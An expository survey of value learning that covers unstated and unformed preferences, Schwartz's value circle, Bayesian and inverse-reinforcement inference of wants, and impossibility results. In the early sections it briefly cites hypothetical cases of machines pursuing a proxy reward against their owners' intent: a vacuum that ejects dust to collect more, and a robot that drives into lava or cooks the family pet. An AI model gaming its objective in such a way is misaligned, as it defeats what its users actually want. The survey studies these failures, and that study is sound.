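# Empirical models of human values and the prediction of preferences nobody has stated

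## Preferences that nobody has stated

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can find out what people want, so that it can act for them. Its methods mostly rely on what people say, what they choose and how they rate what they get. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives an example of a preference that such evidence can miss. He does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show it, say by running away from one. Most people have never stated or shown this preference, so a household machine that relied only on their records would find no evidence of it, though any stranger could predict it.

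People care about many things without ever saying or showing it. A machine with any freedom to act on their behalf has to predict what those things are, and somebody has to judge whether its predictions are good.

### Stated, unstated and unformed preferences

A preference is one person's ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls this a subjective comparative evaluation, whereas a word like "good" assesses a single thing. A value is something a person cares about across many situations, and it helps explain their preferences. Someone who values bodily safety will prefer an empty bedroom to one with a scorpion in it, and a working smoke alarm to a broken one.

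Usage in the field is looser than this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls "human values" a notoriously imprecise term and notes that the dominant approach defines values in terms of preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that a list of rankings makes it hard to separate what a person enduringly cares about from a passing whim. De Font-Reaulx himself invites readers to take "value" to mean "desire" or "preference."

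Engineers usually give a machine its aims as a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is. The reward function a designer writes down is called a proxy reward, because it stands in for the one the designer meant.

An unspecified preference is one that the person has neither stated nor shown in behaviour. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a woman who tells a household robot to go to the purple door but forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. A robot that maximises a reward gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out. The instruction about the vase is easy to forget because the vase is already intact, and people seldom think to ask for what they already have.

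A misspecified preference is one that a person has stated, but in a way that doesn't match what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a vacuum cleaner whose owner wants a clean floor but asks it to collect dust. The vacuum cleaner ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more.

In practice, leaving a preference out often amounts to misstating it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and who never thinks of lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain detector produces a meaningless reading, but the reward function still turns that reading into a score, and the robot may drive straight in.

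People are only moderately good at stating what they want, even with money at stake. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 adults in the United States choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI system that would choose for them in 13 new pairs. The participants also made the new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 71% of those choices using the written instructions and 74% using the 13 earlier choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two earlier choices were enough to equal the instructions. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the earlier choices, so the problem seems to be how people write instructions rather than language itself. The gap between the two methods is small, and about a quarter of the participants did better with instructions, but participants were no better than chance at picking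 the method that suited them.

People could at least show those lottery preferences. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) examines requirements that users leave out altogether. It tested 16 models in 205 simulated scenarios where the request looked simple but carried an unstated requirement, such as one about privacy or accessibility. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

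Some preferences do not exist yet. A first-time buyer of hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, has no view on it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) models such a buyer as someone who has views on only some of the features that will matter, and who forms more as the conversation supplies examples and explanations. In a study of 25 people shopping for a sweater, every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. They named a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. This establishes only that they then wrote something down, and they might have written something else a week later.

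AI agents often struggle to satisfy preferences that users have not yet formed. In Saracay and colleagues' shopping benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the buyer's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when a simulated buyer had to form them in conversation. A second benchmark, *ACCORD* (2026), includes "triggered preferences", such as a runner's wish for carbon-fibre plates that arises only when the agent mentions a shoe that has them. Direct questions cannot elicit these preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time.

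Psychologists had reached a similar view of people long before. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, and that people build specific preferences from more basic values as needed. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews the best-known evidence, which comes from gambles. Players in a Las Vegas casino were offered two bets. One had an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24, and the other had a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 and otherwise lost 5. Players chose the two about equally often, yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet then demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one, so which bet they preferred depended on whether they were asked to choose or to set a price. Economists eventually eliminated these reversals, but only in markets with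 repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

This matters for prediction because there may be no correct answer to predict. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran argue that most work on AI alignment treats preferences as fixed targets, when people form them partly through dealing with the technology itself. The worry seems fair for lug depth but overstated for scorpions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of gaps in a person's preferences helps explain why. Some gaps close in exactly one way once the person reflects or learns more. Others could close in several ways, and some never close, as when a person cannot rank the death of one friend against the deaths of two acquaintances. A model can reasonably predict a single answer where reflection would lead to one, but where several answers are possible, the most it can reasonably give is a probability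 for each.

### The value generalization problem

De Font-Reaulx writes a value as a pair ⟨*o*, *v*⟩, where *o* is an outcome and *v* is a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. Because the judgement is hypothetical, someone can have a value about scorpions before encountering one. The definition also assumes that there is a definite judgement to make, so it fits unformed preferences poorly. All of a person's pairs make up their value function, *V*, and the pairs they ever communicate form a subset of it, *S*.

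A machine builds its own estimate, *V′*. Suppose that it does perfectly on the evidence:

*V′*(*o*) = *V*(*o*) for every outcome *o* in *S*.

This leaves *V′*(*o*) free to take any value for an outcome outside *S*. Two models might have the right numbers for tuna, van Gogh and the latest tax rise, while one scores the scorpion at −80 and the other at +5, and nothing in *S* would favour either score. De Font-Reaulx uses the term "value generalization problem" for the problem of predicting all of a person's values from the few that anyone can observe.

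Any program that learns from examples has to generalise beyond them, but predictions of unstated preferences are especially hard to check. The developer of a program that recognises cats can test it on new photographs that are known to show cats. The nearest equivalent here is to hide part of *S* from the model and see whether the model recovers it. But the hidden part still consists of things that people do express, and the outcomes they never express anything about may be different in kind, such as rarer, more remote, more private, or too awful to have come up. Asking people directly works for the scorpion, but if a preference is unformed, the question may help to create the answer.

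The problem grows as machines become able to do more. A program that picks the next song only needs to predict preferences about songs. A machine that can switch ten independent features of the world on or off can bring about 1,024 different outcomes, and one that can switch thirty can bring about more than a billion, but the person it serves still supplies evidence at the same slow rate. De Font-Reaulx adds that a machine more capable than people could bring about unprecedented outcomes, including catastrophes, and would need to predict preferences about those too.

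Errors also do more harm when a system can act on them. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a domestic robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious but misses what the animal means to the family, and so cooks it. A recipe program with the same gap in its knowledge would only print an offensive suggestion.

An obvious remedy is to use data about other people. Spotify uses correlations between a listener's habits and everybody else's to predict, rather well, whether that listener will like a band they have never heard. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work for all of life, for two reasons. First, many situations are so personal that nobody else's record is a good guide. A correlation between income and a taste for opera, for example, does little to predict what one particular person wants said at their father's funeral. Second, there are no records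 of outcomes that have never happened to anyone.

The second reason holds only for a system that treats each outcome as a separate item, as a music service treats a track. A system that describes outcomes by their features could predict preferences about a scorpion from its resemblance to a wasp or a snake. The scorpion is an easy case, though, and testing would have to show whether this also works for outcomes very different from any on record.

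### Working back from a choice

Even *S* has to be inferred, because an observer sees acts rather than values, and many values fit the same act. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a shopper called Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can.

Bayesian inference is the standard method for weighing such explanations. It starts from a prior, the probability of each explanation before the evidence comes in, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true. Rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the posterior, the probability after the evidence. To put invented numbers on Ben, suppose that he wants either anchovies or tuna, that he picks the anchovy can 95% of the time if he wants anchovies, and that he picks it by mistake 5% of the time if he wants tuna. If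 the observer starts with a 10% prior that he wants anchovies, then:

P(wants anchovies | picks anchovies) = (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68

An observer who knows that Ben has always hated anchovies might start with a probability of 1%. The same choice raises that probability to only about 16%, so a mistake is still the more likely explanation.

The choice multiplies the odds by 19 (95 divided by 5) in both cases, so the difference between the two figures comes from the prior. If Ben took the anchovies again the next week, the figures would rise to about 98% and 78%, assuming his mistakes are independent. But they may not be. If he wrongly believes that the blue can holds tuna, he will reach for it every week, and the observer will grow more confident of a false conclusion.

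The method therefore needs two outside inputs, a sensible prior and an account of how often, and in what way, people fail to choose what they want. For the prior, Sarma and Hay suggest starting from the emotional systems that all mammals share, so that a machine could learn from fewer examples. The 5% was an assumption about Ben's errors, and impossibility theorems limit how much we can infer about such errors from behaviour alone.

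An observer has to estimate what a person wants and what they believe together, since a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe a student, Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or been nearly sure it was shut but needed a book badly enough to try, or only meant to use the night drop box.

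A model of preference is generative when it describes how values and beliefs produce choices. Such a model can be used to infer the wants behind a choice and to predict choices that nobody has yet observed. The alternative is a set of learned cues, such as "people want what they walk towards". Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared the two using animated scenes of a hungry student. In one, he walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Onlookers conclude that he most wanted Mexican food, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

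The generative program produced the same conclusion. It modelled a walker who sees what is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs, and mostly takes the easiest route to what he wants. Over 73 scenes, its estimates correlated with the average ratings of 16 people at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations for a cue-based model were 0.62 and 0.77, so the generative program's advantage was almost entirely in estimating desires. These figures measure only agreement with the raters. The walker was a triangle on a screen and had no real desires, so the experiment is good evidence about how people guess what others want but cannot show whether they guess correctly.

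The student's three trucks were also listed from the start. To predict preferences about things that nobody has listed, a model needs some account of how one value bears on another. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin wants no scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens health and bodily integrity, which the cousin surely values. He offers a formula for such inferences and argues that they could largely solve the value generalization problem.

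Building such a model takes several steps. The first is to choose a way to describe values, since a bare ranking cannot record why a person wants something. The model then has to infer values from choices and statements that contain errors, and extend them to outcomes for which there is no evidence. Next, the machine has to either act on its prediction or ask the person. *iPrefBench* (2026), a set of 130 incomplete requests to a phone assistant, focuses on this decision. The user's history contains some of the missing details, and only the user can supply the others. The last step is to test the prediction against what the person wants, but when the person never expressed the preference, it is not obvious what to compare the prediction with.

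## Choosing how to describe human values

To predict what someone would want, a modeller must first decide what to record about them. The simplest record is a list of past choices, and most AI research uses something close to it. Researchers in several fields have proposed richer descriptions, hoping that a few facts about what a person values will explain many of their preferences. Psychologists have tested one of these descriptions on hundreds of thousands of people, but there is much less evidence for the others.

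### Schwartz's circle

In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people in all societies recognise the same ten basic values and differ in how important they find each one. He placed the ten in a circle and sorted them into four groups:

- Openness to change: self-direction (thinking and acting for oneself), stimulation (novelty) and hedonism (pleasure)
- Self-enhancement: achievement (success that others admire) and power (status and control)
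- Conservation: security (a safe, stable society), conformity (following rules) and tradition (keeping customs)
- Self-transcendence: benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) and universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature)

The list wraps around, so universalism sits next to self-direction.

The order depends on which values a person can pursue at the same time. Neighbouring values share a motive, so one action often serves both. A promotion, for example, can bring both admiration and authority. Opposite values tend to call for conflicting actions, since time spent helping a colleague in the evening can't be spent on one's own career. But there are exceptions, and Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* that family doctors presumably need both achievement and benevolence, which lie on opposite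 sides.

Researchers measure these values with two main questionnaires. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 57 abstract values, such as equality, and asks people to rate each as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes imaginary people, such as a man who thinks it important to listen to those who are different from him, and asks respondents how much each one is like them. Because some people rate everything highly, researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their scores (centring).

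The circle comes from multidimensional scaling. Researchers calculate how strongly each pair of items correlates across respondents, and a program arranges the items as points on a flat map so that the distances match the correlations as closely as possible. Items that the same people tend to rate highly end up close together. If the theory is right, the items about power will lie beside those about achievement and across from those about universalism. An analyst judges by eye whether they do.

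Scores on different groups of values are correlated, so a person's score on one group can help predict their scores on the others. *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) estimated these correlations from 466,047 respondents in 376 samples across 104 countries.

| Pair of groups | Position on the circle | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change and conservation | Opposite | −0.73 |
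| Self-enhancement and self-transcendence | Opposite | −0.56 |
| Openness to change and self-transcendence | Neighbours | −0.41 |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbours | −0.41 |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Neighbours | 0.09 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbours | 0.08 |

If *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a person's score lies above or below the average, and *r* is the correlation between two groups of values, the best straight-line guess is:

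predicted *z* on the second group = *r* × *z* on the first, with a typical error of √(1 − *r*²)

Suppose Anna scores one standard deviation above average on openness to change. The best guess for her conservation score is then 0.73 standard deviations below average, with a typical error of 0.68 standard deviations, compared with 1 if we knew nothing about her. Her openness score barely helps us guess how much she values self-enhancement, because the correlation is 0.09, which leaves the typical error above 0.99.

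Some of this predictive power is an artefact of centring, which makes a person's four scores add up to roughly zero, so a high score on one group forces the others down. Four equally variable scores that always sum to zero must have correlations that average −1/3, whatever people value, and the six figures in the table average −0.32. The finding is therefore how far each pair's correlation departs from that average. When Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis without centring, almost all the correlations turned positive, even between opposites, though their rank order stayed much the same. A modeller can reasonably use the circle to guess which values Anna puts first, but not how much she cares about any of them in absolute terms.

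### How well the circle holds up

For the theory's first decade, researchers tested it by inspecting maps produced by multidimensional scaling. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, note that such judgements are subjective and that earlier work had found the method biased towards showing a circle. Schwartz and Boehnke (2004), in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, carried out the first statistical test. Confirmatory factor analysis measures how far data depart from a pattern of correlations that researchers specify in advance. Data from 10,857 people in 46 samples from 27 countries supported ten distinct values in a modified version of the circle with uneven spacing. Steinmetz and colleagues object that this test pooled all the samples, so it could not show whether the circle held in some cultures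 and failed in others.

In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Demirutku and colleagues (2012) later divided the circle into 19 narrower values and wrote a new questionnaire to measure them, which they gave to 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. The analysis distinguished all 19 values, the maps largely reproduced the predicted order, and each value had its own pattern of correlations with people's beliefs. Finer divisions should help a predictor. In the original list, for example, universalism covers both concern for nature and tolerance of other people, and a person may have much of one and little of the other.

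The largest test of the circle is the meta-analysis by Steinmetz and colleagues, which covers 251,239 people. In a circular arrangement, the correlation between two values depends on the angle *θ* between them, and it falls until they are directly opposite. In its simplest form the curve is:

correlation = *a* + *b* cos *θ*

Steinmetz and colleagues collected 318 tables of correlations, grouped those with similar patterns into eight clusters, and fitted a curve of this type to each cluster. They measured the misfit with a standard index that is zero for a perfect fit, and accepted any value below 0.06.

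In three clusters, the misfit was between 0.000 and 0.057 and the values fell in nearly the predicted order. These clusters contained about 122,000 people, just under half of the total. Two others, containing about 94,000 people, clearly failed, with misfits of 0.080 and 0.092. Their values formed two clumps, with openness and self-enhancement in one and conservation and self-transcendence in the other. A sixth cluster fitted the curve well, but all ten values lay in one half of the circle, perhaps because respondents rated everything alike. The last two had roughly the right order, but one fitted poorly and the software could not produce a fit measure for the other. Most researchers did not reply to requests for data, and the analysis included only 88 of 392 eligible studies.

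National wealth explains some of the failures. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries Still Remains an Ellipse*, used 98 samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey, which is repeated every two years. They described the circle with two axes, one running from concern for others to concern for oneself, and the other from growth (openness and self-transcendence) to self-protection (conservation and self-enhancement). The growth axis accounted for 22.0% of the variation in answers in Austria in 2002 but for less than 5% in samples from Romania, Turkey, Ukraine, Hungary and Slovakia. Its share correlated at 0.76 with a country's level of development. When one axis shrinks, the circle flattens to an ellipse, and in the poorest countries it comes close to a single line.

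Rudnev and colleagues found a similar pattern outside Europe. In poorer countries, people who value openness tend to give lower priority to self-transcendence. In richer countries the two are more independent. The opposition between openness and conservation is about equally strong everywhere. Rudnev and colleagues doubt that the pattern is an artefact of measurement, since three different questionnaires gave the same result. A model fitted in Austria would therefore guess wrong about many people in Romania, even if the score it starts from were measured perfectly for each person.

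All of these correlations compare people with one another, but a machine may serve only one person. Rudnev and colleagues cite Gollan and Witte (2014), who found that the circle described the priorities of more than 70% of individual Europeans quite well, though it did worse in the south and east. Coelho and colleagues asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil how similar the values were in meaning, rather than how important they were. In one study, 109 students rated 120 pairs. The resulting maps broadly matched Schwartz's. This is reassuring about the circle, but it also means that some of the pattern in the questionnaires may come from how people understand the words and not from conflicts between their motives.

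The circle is much less useful for predicting what a person will do. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) matched the values of 20,464 voters to political scientists' ratings of the parties they had voted for. After allowing for age and gender, the ten values explained 8% of the variation within countries in how culturally liberal or traditional the chosen party was, 4% of the variation in its economic position and 1% in how strongly it opposed elites. Among voters with a college degree, the cultural and economic figures rose to 13% and 10%.

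Eight per cent is a strong result for this field. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen cite a study of more than 200 behaviours in which only religious ones, such as praying, were as strongly linked to values. But it reduces the typical error in predicting a single vote by only about 4%. The questionnaire has just two or three items for each value, so better measurement would probably help. The links also vary by region. Voters who valued tradition leaned towards economically right-wing parties in western Europe but left-wing ones in post-communist countries.

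Schwartz's values remain a convenient common vocabulary, and AI researchers have used them in tests such as the Deep Value Benchmark. But they are very coarse for predicting unstated preferences. A modeller can't infer from a person's high score on security that a scorpion in the bedroom threatens that security. The modeller still needs a way to connect broad values to particular things, for instance by linking them as means and ends.

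### Emotions shared with other mammals

Sarma and Hay base their description of human values on the brain rather than on questionnaires. They suggest that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They propose that a machine start with the mammalian values and learn the rest by observing people.

The mammalian part uses a list of seven emotional systems from the neuroscientists Panksepp and Biven, who trace them mostly to regions beneath the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that supports reasoning. Seeking drives exploration and supports the other systems, as when a mother looks for food for her young. Rage directs an animal at a particular threat. Fear usually makes it freeze first and flee later. Lust leads to courtship and mating, and care leads to tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones. Panic, or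 grief, is the pain a young animal feels when separated from its caregivers, and it pushes animals to form bonds. Play looks like fighting, but the animals take turns being dominant, and it helps them make friends and learn survival skills. Panksepp and Biven associate seeking with the brain's dopamine pathways and care with the hormone oxytocin. The location of play in the brain is the least certain.

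A short list like this could be useful because many different wants may have the same source. Sarma and Hay illustrate the general idea with two friends choosing a restaurant. One asks for Indian food and the other for Italian, but if the first wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, Thai food will satisfy both. An observer who had recorded only "Indian" and "Italian" would have no reason to suggest Thai food.

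A better starting point should let the machine learn from fewer examples, and so do less damage while it learns. In Ben's case, an observer who starts with a 10% probability that he wants anchovies passes 95% after seeing him pick them twice, while one who starts at 1% needs to see a third choice. The difference is only one choice because each is strong evidence, multiplying the odds by 19. If each multiplied the odds by just 1.5, the difference would be about six choices.

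The general principle is sound as long as the starting model is accurate. An inaccurate model has the opposite effect, because the machine needs extra evidence to overcome it. We still need to test whether the seven systems are a good guide to what people want. Sarma and Hay present their proposal as a hypothesis and report no experiment, but they do suggest one. It would use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, to analyse videos of humans and other mammals and compare the inferred goals.

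Even the list of emotions is disputed. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) favour a rival view, that emotions arise in particular social and cultural circumstances and are not basic universal categories. Sarma and Hay acknowledge that there are competing theories.

The proposal seems most promising for preferences that nearly everyone shares. Fear easily explains the scorpion example. Grief can explain why a man cares what people say at his father's funeral, but not what he wants them to say. Sarma and Hay's example of the robot that cooks the family pet has the same difficulty. They admit that the line between pets and food is far from obvious and that a farm animal may be both. A robot with a perfect model of mammalian care would still have to learn from the family it serves which animals it must not cook.

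### What people attend to when they choose

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that one-word values like "freedom" are too vague to guide a choice. People who value honesty may mean different things by it. One might watch for places where their evidence is weak, another for ways a listener could misunderstand them, and a third for a feeling that their words match who they are. Klingefjord and colleagues treat these as three separate values.

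Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of a value draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor and depends on the difference between intrinsic value, which a thing has for its own sake, and instrumental value, which it has because it leads to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Being open matters only as a means to having dinner there, while intimacy is part of what the person cherishes about the friendship. Klingefjord and colleagues use the term "attentional policy" for any criterion that people attend to when making a choice. They define a value as a set of attentional policies that are not merely instrumental and that people often use together in the same kind of situation.

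People rarely talk about their values in this way, so a chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews participants to draw out the criteria. Each participant picks a difficult question someone might ask an AI system, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and says what the system should consider in its reply. If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good it protects. It may also ask about a time the participant lived by the value, or about somebody they admire and what that person would attend to. It then checks that the criteria are not merely instrumental and writes them up as a "values card" with a title, a summary and a short list. The participant can edit the card until it seems right.

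Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and judge whether that person has become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues use the majority verdicts to link the cards into a network they call a moral graph. The graph is meant to guide an AI system that serves many people, so it describes a population's considered judgements better than it describes any one person's preferences.

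Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% finished with a card, including some who had begun with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 links. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought their value's place in the graph was fair.

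The most relevant result for prediction is from a test of whether the cards apply beyond the situation that produced them. Participants saw cards from their own scenario and two others, and chose those that would be wise to apply in their own. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the cards generalise. They may be right, but the rates would also be equal if the cards were too vague to favour any situation. The software had also selected the displayed cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, which would make cards from other scenarios look more relevant than they usually are.

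The trial also measured whether people endorsed their cards, but did not test whether the cards predicted their later choices. Participants said the interview gave them a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but it would have this effect whether it uncovered existing values or helped to create new ones. GPT-4 also chose the follow-up questions and wrote the stories, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that its biases could have swayed people. The obvious next experiment would be to write cards for a group of people, wait a month, and see whether someone who read the cards could predict their choices in new situations better than someone who knew only their earlier choices.

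### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Most research on AI alignment uses none of these descriptions. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024 and coded how each one treated values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in. They also found that 87% relied on maximising utility, a single number for how good an outcome is, and 91% did not specify whose values they addressed.

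These figures apply to only part of the field. Smart and colleagues sampled papers that cited at least one of four influential works, three of which are about training AI systems with human feedback. In such training, people typically choose which of two answers they prefer, so papers that build on it were likely to use preferences. Some of the coding was also unreliable. Pairs of coders agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values. After correcting for chance, agreement on the second question was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the 82% figure is more trustworthy than the 79%.

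*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that it is a mistake to describe human values as a ranking of preferences. Its first reason builds on the finding that people construct their preferences. A ranking records only the result of that process and leaves out the meaning of concepts like "cruel" or "generous", which both describe and judge an action, and which people use to work out what they think about unfamiliar cases.

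Their second reason concerns the mathematics. A well-known theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern states that if a person's preferences obey certain rules of consistency, some utility function *U* exists such that:

the person prefers *A* to *B* exactly when the expected value of *U*(*A*) is greater than that of *U*(*B*)

One of the rules is completeness, which requires the person to be able to compare every pair of options. Gaps in a person's preferences, such as between a friend's death and the deaths of two acquaintances, break this rule. Giving both outcomes the same score does not solve the problem, because any tiny improvement to one would then decide the choice, whereas a person who is truly torn would remain torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives such as keeping a separate score for each value, so that one option beats another only if it is at least as good on every score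 and better on at least one. This describes the person more accurately, but it also leaves more choices undecided, which is a drawback for a machine that has to act.

Third, the usual kind of reward function scores one moment at a time, so it cannot express some preferences about sequences of events. Someone who likes to eat at a different restaurant each week has no fixed score for any restaurant, because the score depends on where they ate the week before. An engineer can solve this by including last week's restaurant in the description of the present, but must first realise that it matters.

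The best defence of preferences is that they can represent far more than these objections suggest. If the description of an outcome is detailed enough to include its history and the motives behind it, a ranking of outcomes can reflect anything a person cares about. A value that never affected any ranking, even a hypothetical one, would make no difference to what a machine should do. Past choices are also easy to record, and in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment they worked at least as well as written instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede part of this, calling the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics. They also accept reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to compare everything on one scale.

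The reply works for a complete ranking, but a machine only ever has a small part of one. Suppose two people have each chosen Indian food over Italian ten times, one because she loves spice and the other because he avoids wheat. Their records are identical, yet she would enjoy spicy wheat noodles and he would refuse them. A complete ranking of all meals would distinguish them, but that ranking is what the machine has to predict. Preferences may well be enough to check a prediction once both people have been offered the noodles, but to make the prediction, the machine needs some information about why each of them chose Indian food.

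## Separating what people want from the errors they make

A third customer might also have ordered Indian food ten times, but only because she wrongly believes that the Italian restaurant she prefers has closed. A machine that assumes she ordered what she most wanted will make many other wrong predictions about her preferences. To avoid this, it has to separate what she values from her false beliefs, habits and slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no record of behaviour, however complete, is enough to do this, so some of the information has to come from elsewhere.

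### From choices to a reward function

The main method for inferring wants from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Inferring a reward function is harder than copying the person, but the function can also guide a machine in situations the person has never faced and help it do a task better than they can.

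Early versions assumed that people always act in the best way for their own ends. Many later ones allow for errors by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones. For a choice between A and B, with utilities *u*A and *u*B, the usual rule is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*u*A − *u*B)))

The number *b* measures how consistent the person is. If it is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they almost always pick the option they like better. In tasks with many steps, the utility of an act has to include what the act leads to, so researchers replace *u* with:

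*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (expected *Q* of the best act in the next situation)

Here *r* is the immediate reward for act *a* in situation *s*, and γ sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. The rule gives that figure whenever *b* times the utility gap equals 1, so a gap of 1 with *b* = 1 fits, and so does a gap of 0.5 with *b* = 2. Watching more choices between A and B won't show which pair is right, because both predict 73%.

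For one person this is mostly harmless, since doubling every utility leaves the order of the options unchanged. It matters more when a machine compares people. Suppose Maria picks tea over coffee 73% of the time and Tom picks it 88% of the time, so *b* times the utility gap is about 1 for Maria and 2 for Tom. Tom may want tea twice as much as Maria does, or he may want it equally and choose more consistently. A machine would have to distinguish these cases to decide who should get the last cup.

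Another ambiguity remains even when the rule and the value of *b* are both correct. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour in a single environment leaves part of the reward function undetermined. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme case, a reward function that always fits the data perfectly because it scores each act by the logarithm of how often the person does it. If a man turns left at the bank every morning to buy bread, this function gives the left turn itself a high score. It will still predict a left turn after the bakery moves, when the true reward function would predict that he goes somewhere else. Experiments that change the environment can often resolve this ambiguity, as long as the person acts rationally or the observer knows how they err.

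### How a bias becomes a false value

The noisy choice rule works well for random slips. Someone who prefers A will still choose it more than half the time, so a machine with enough data will at least learn which option they prefer. A systematic bias, such as the false belief Ben may have about which can holds tuna, pushes choices in the same direction every time, so more data doesn't correct it.

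Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that for nine papers out of ten she starts one month ahead and misses the deadline, and for the tenth she starts two months ahead and meets it. An observer who assumes that she knows how long papers take, and that her errors are only noise, will solve the choice rule for the gap:

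*b* × (*u*late − *u*on time) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2

The observer concludes that she strongly prefers to be late. This error is a serious problem for predicting unstated preferences because it will carry over to new cases. A machine that assigned her a preference for missing deadlines might book her a taxi that arrives after her train has left.

The student's behaviour fits two explanations. The obvious one is that she underestimates how long papers take, but she might instead overestimate it and have wanted to finish even later than she did. We reject the second explanation because we already know something about students and deadlines.

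### Why every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this problem into a theorem. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is a reward function, which scores every act in every situation from −1 to 1. *p* is a decision model, an account of how the person gets from values to actions, errors included. It takes in a reward function and produces a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A pair fits the person if:

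*p*(*R*) = π

They make the generous assumption that the machine already knows π perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn by watching. Even so, their first theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some decision model makes the two fit. The one-line proof uses a decision model that produces π whatever reward function it receives. For example, a reward function that gives someone a point for every scorpion in their bedroom fits everything they do, provided that their decision model ignores it.

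A machine that doesn't know the reward function could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between the best achievable score and the score a policy actually gets. Whatever such a machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

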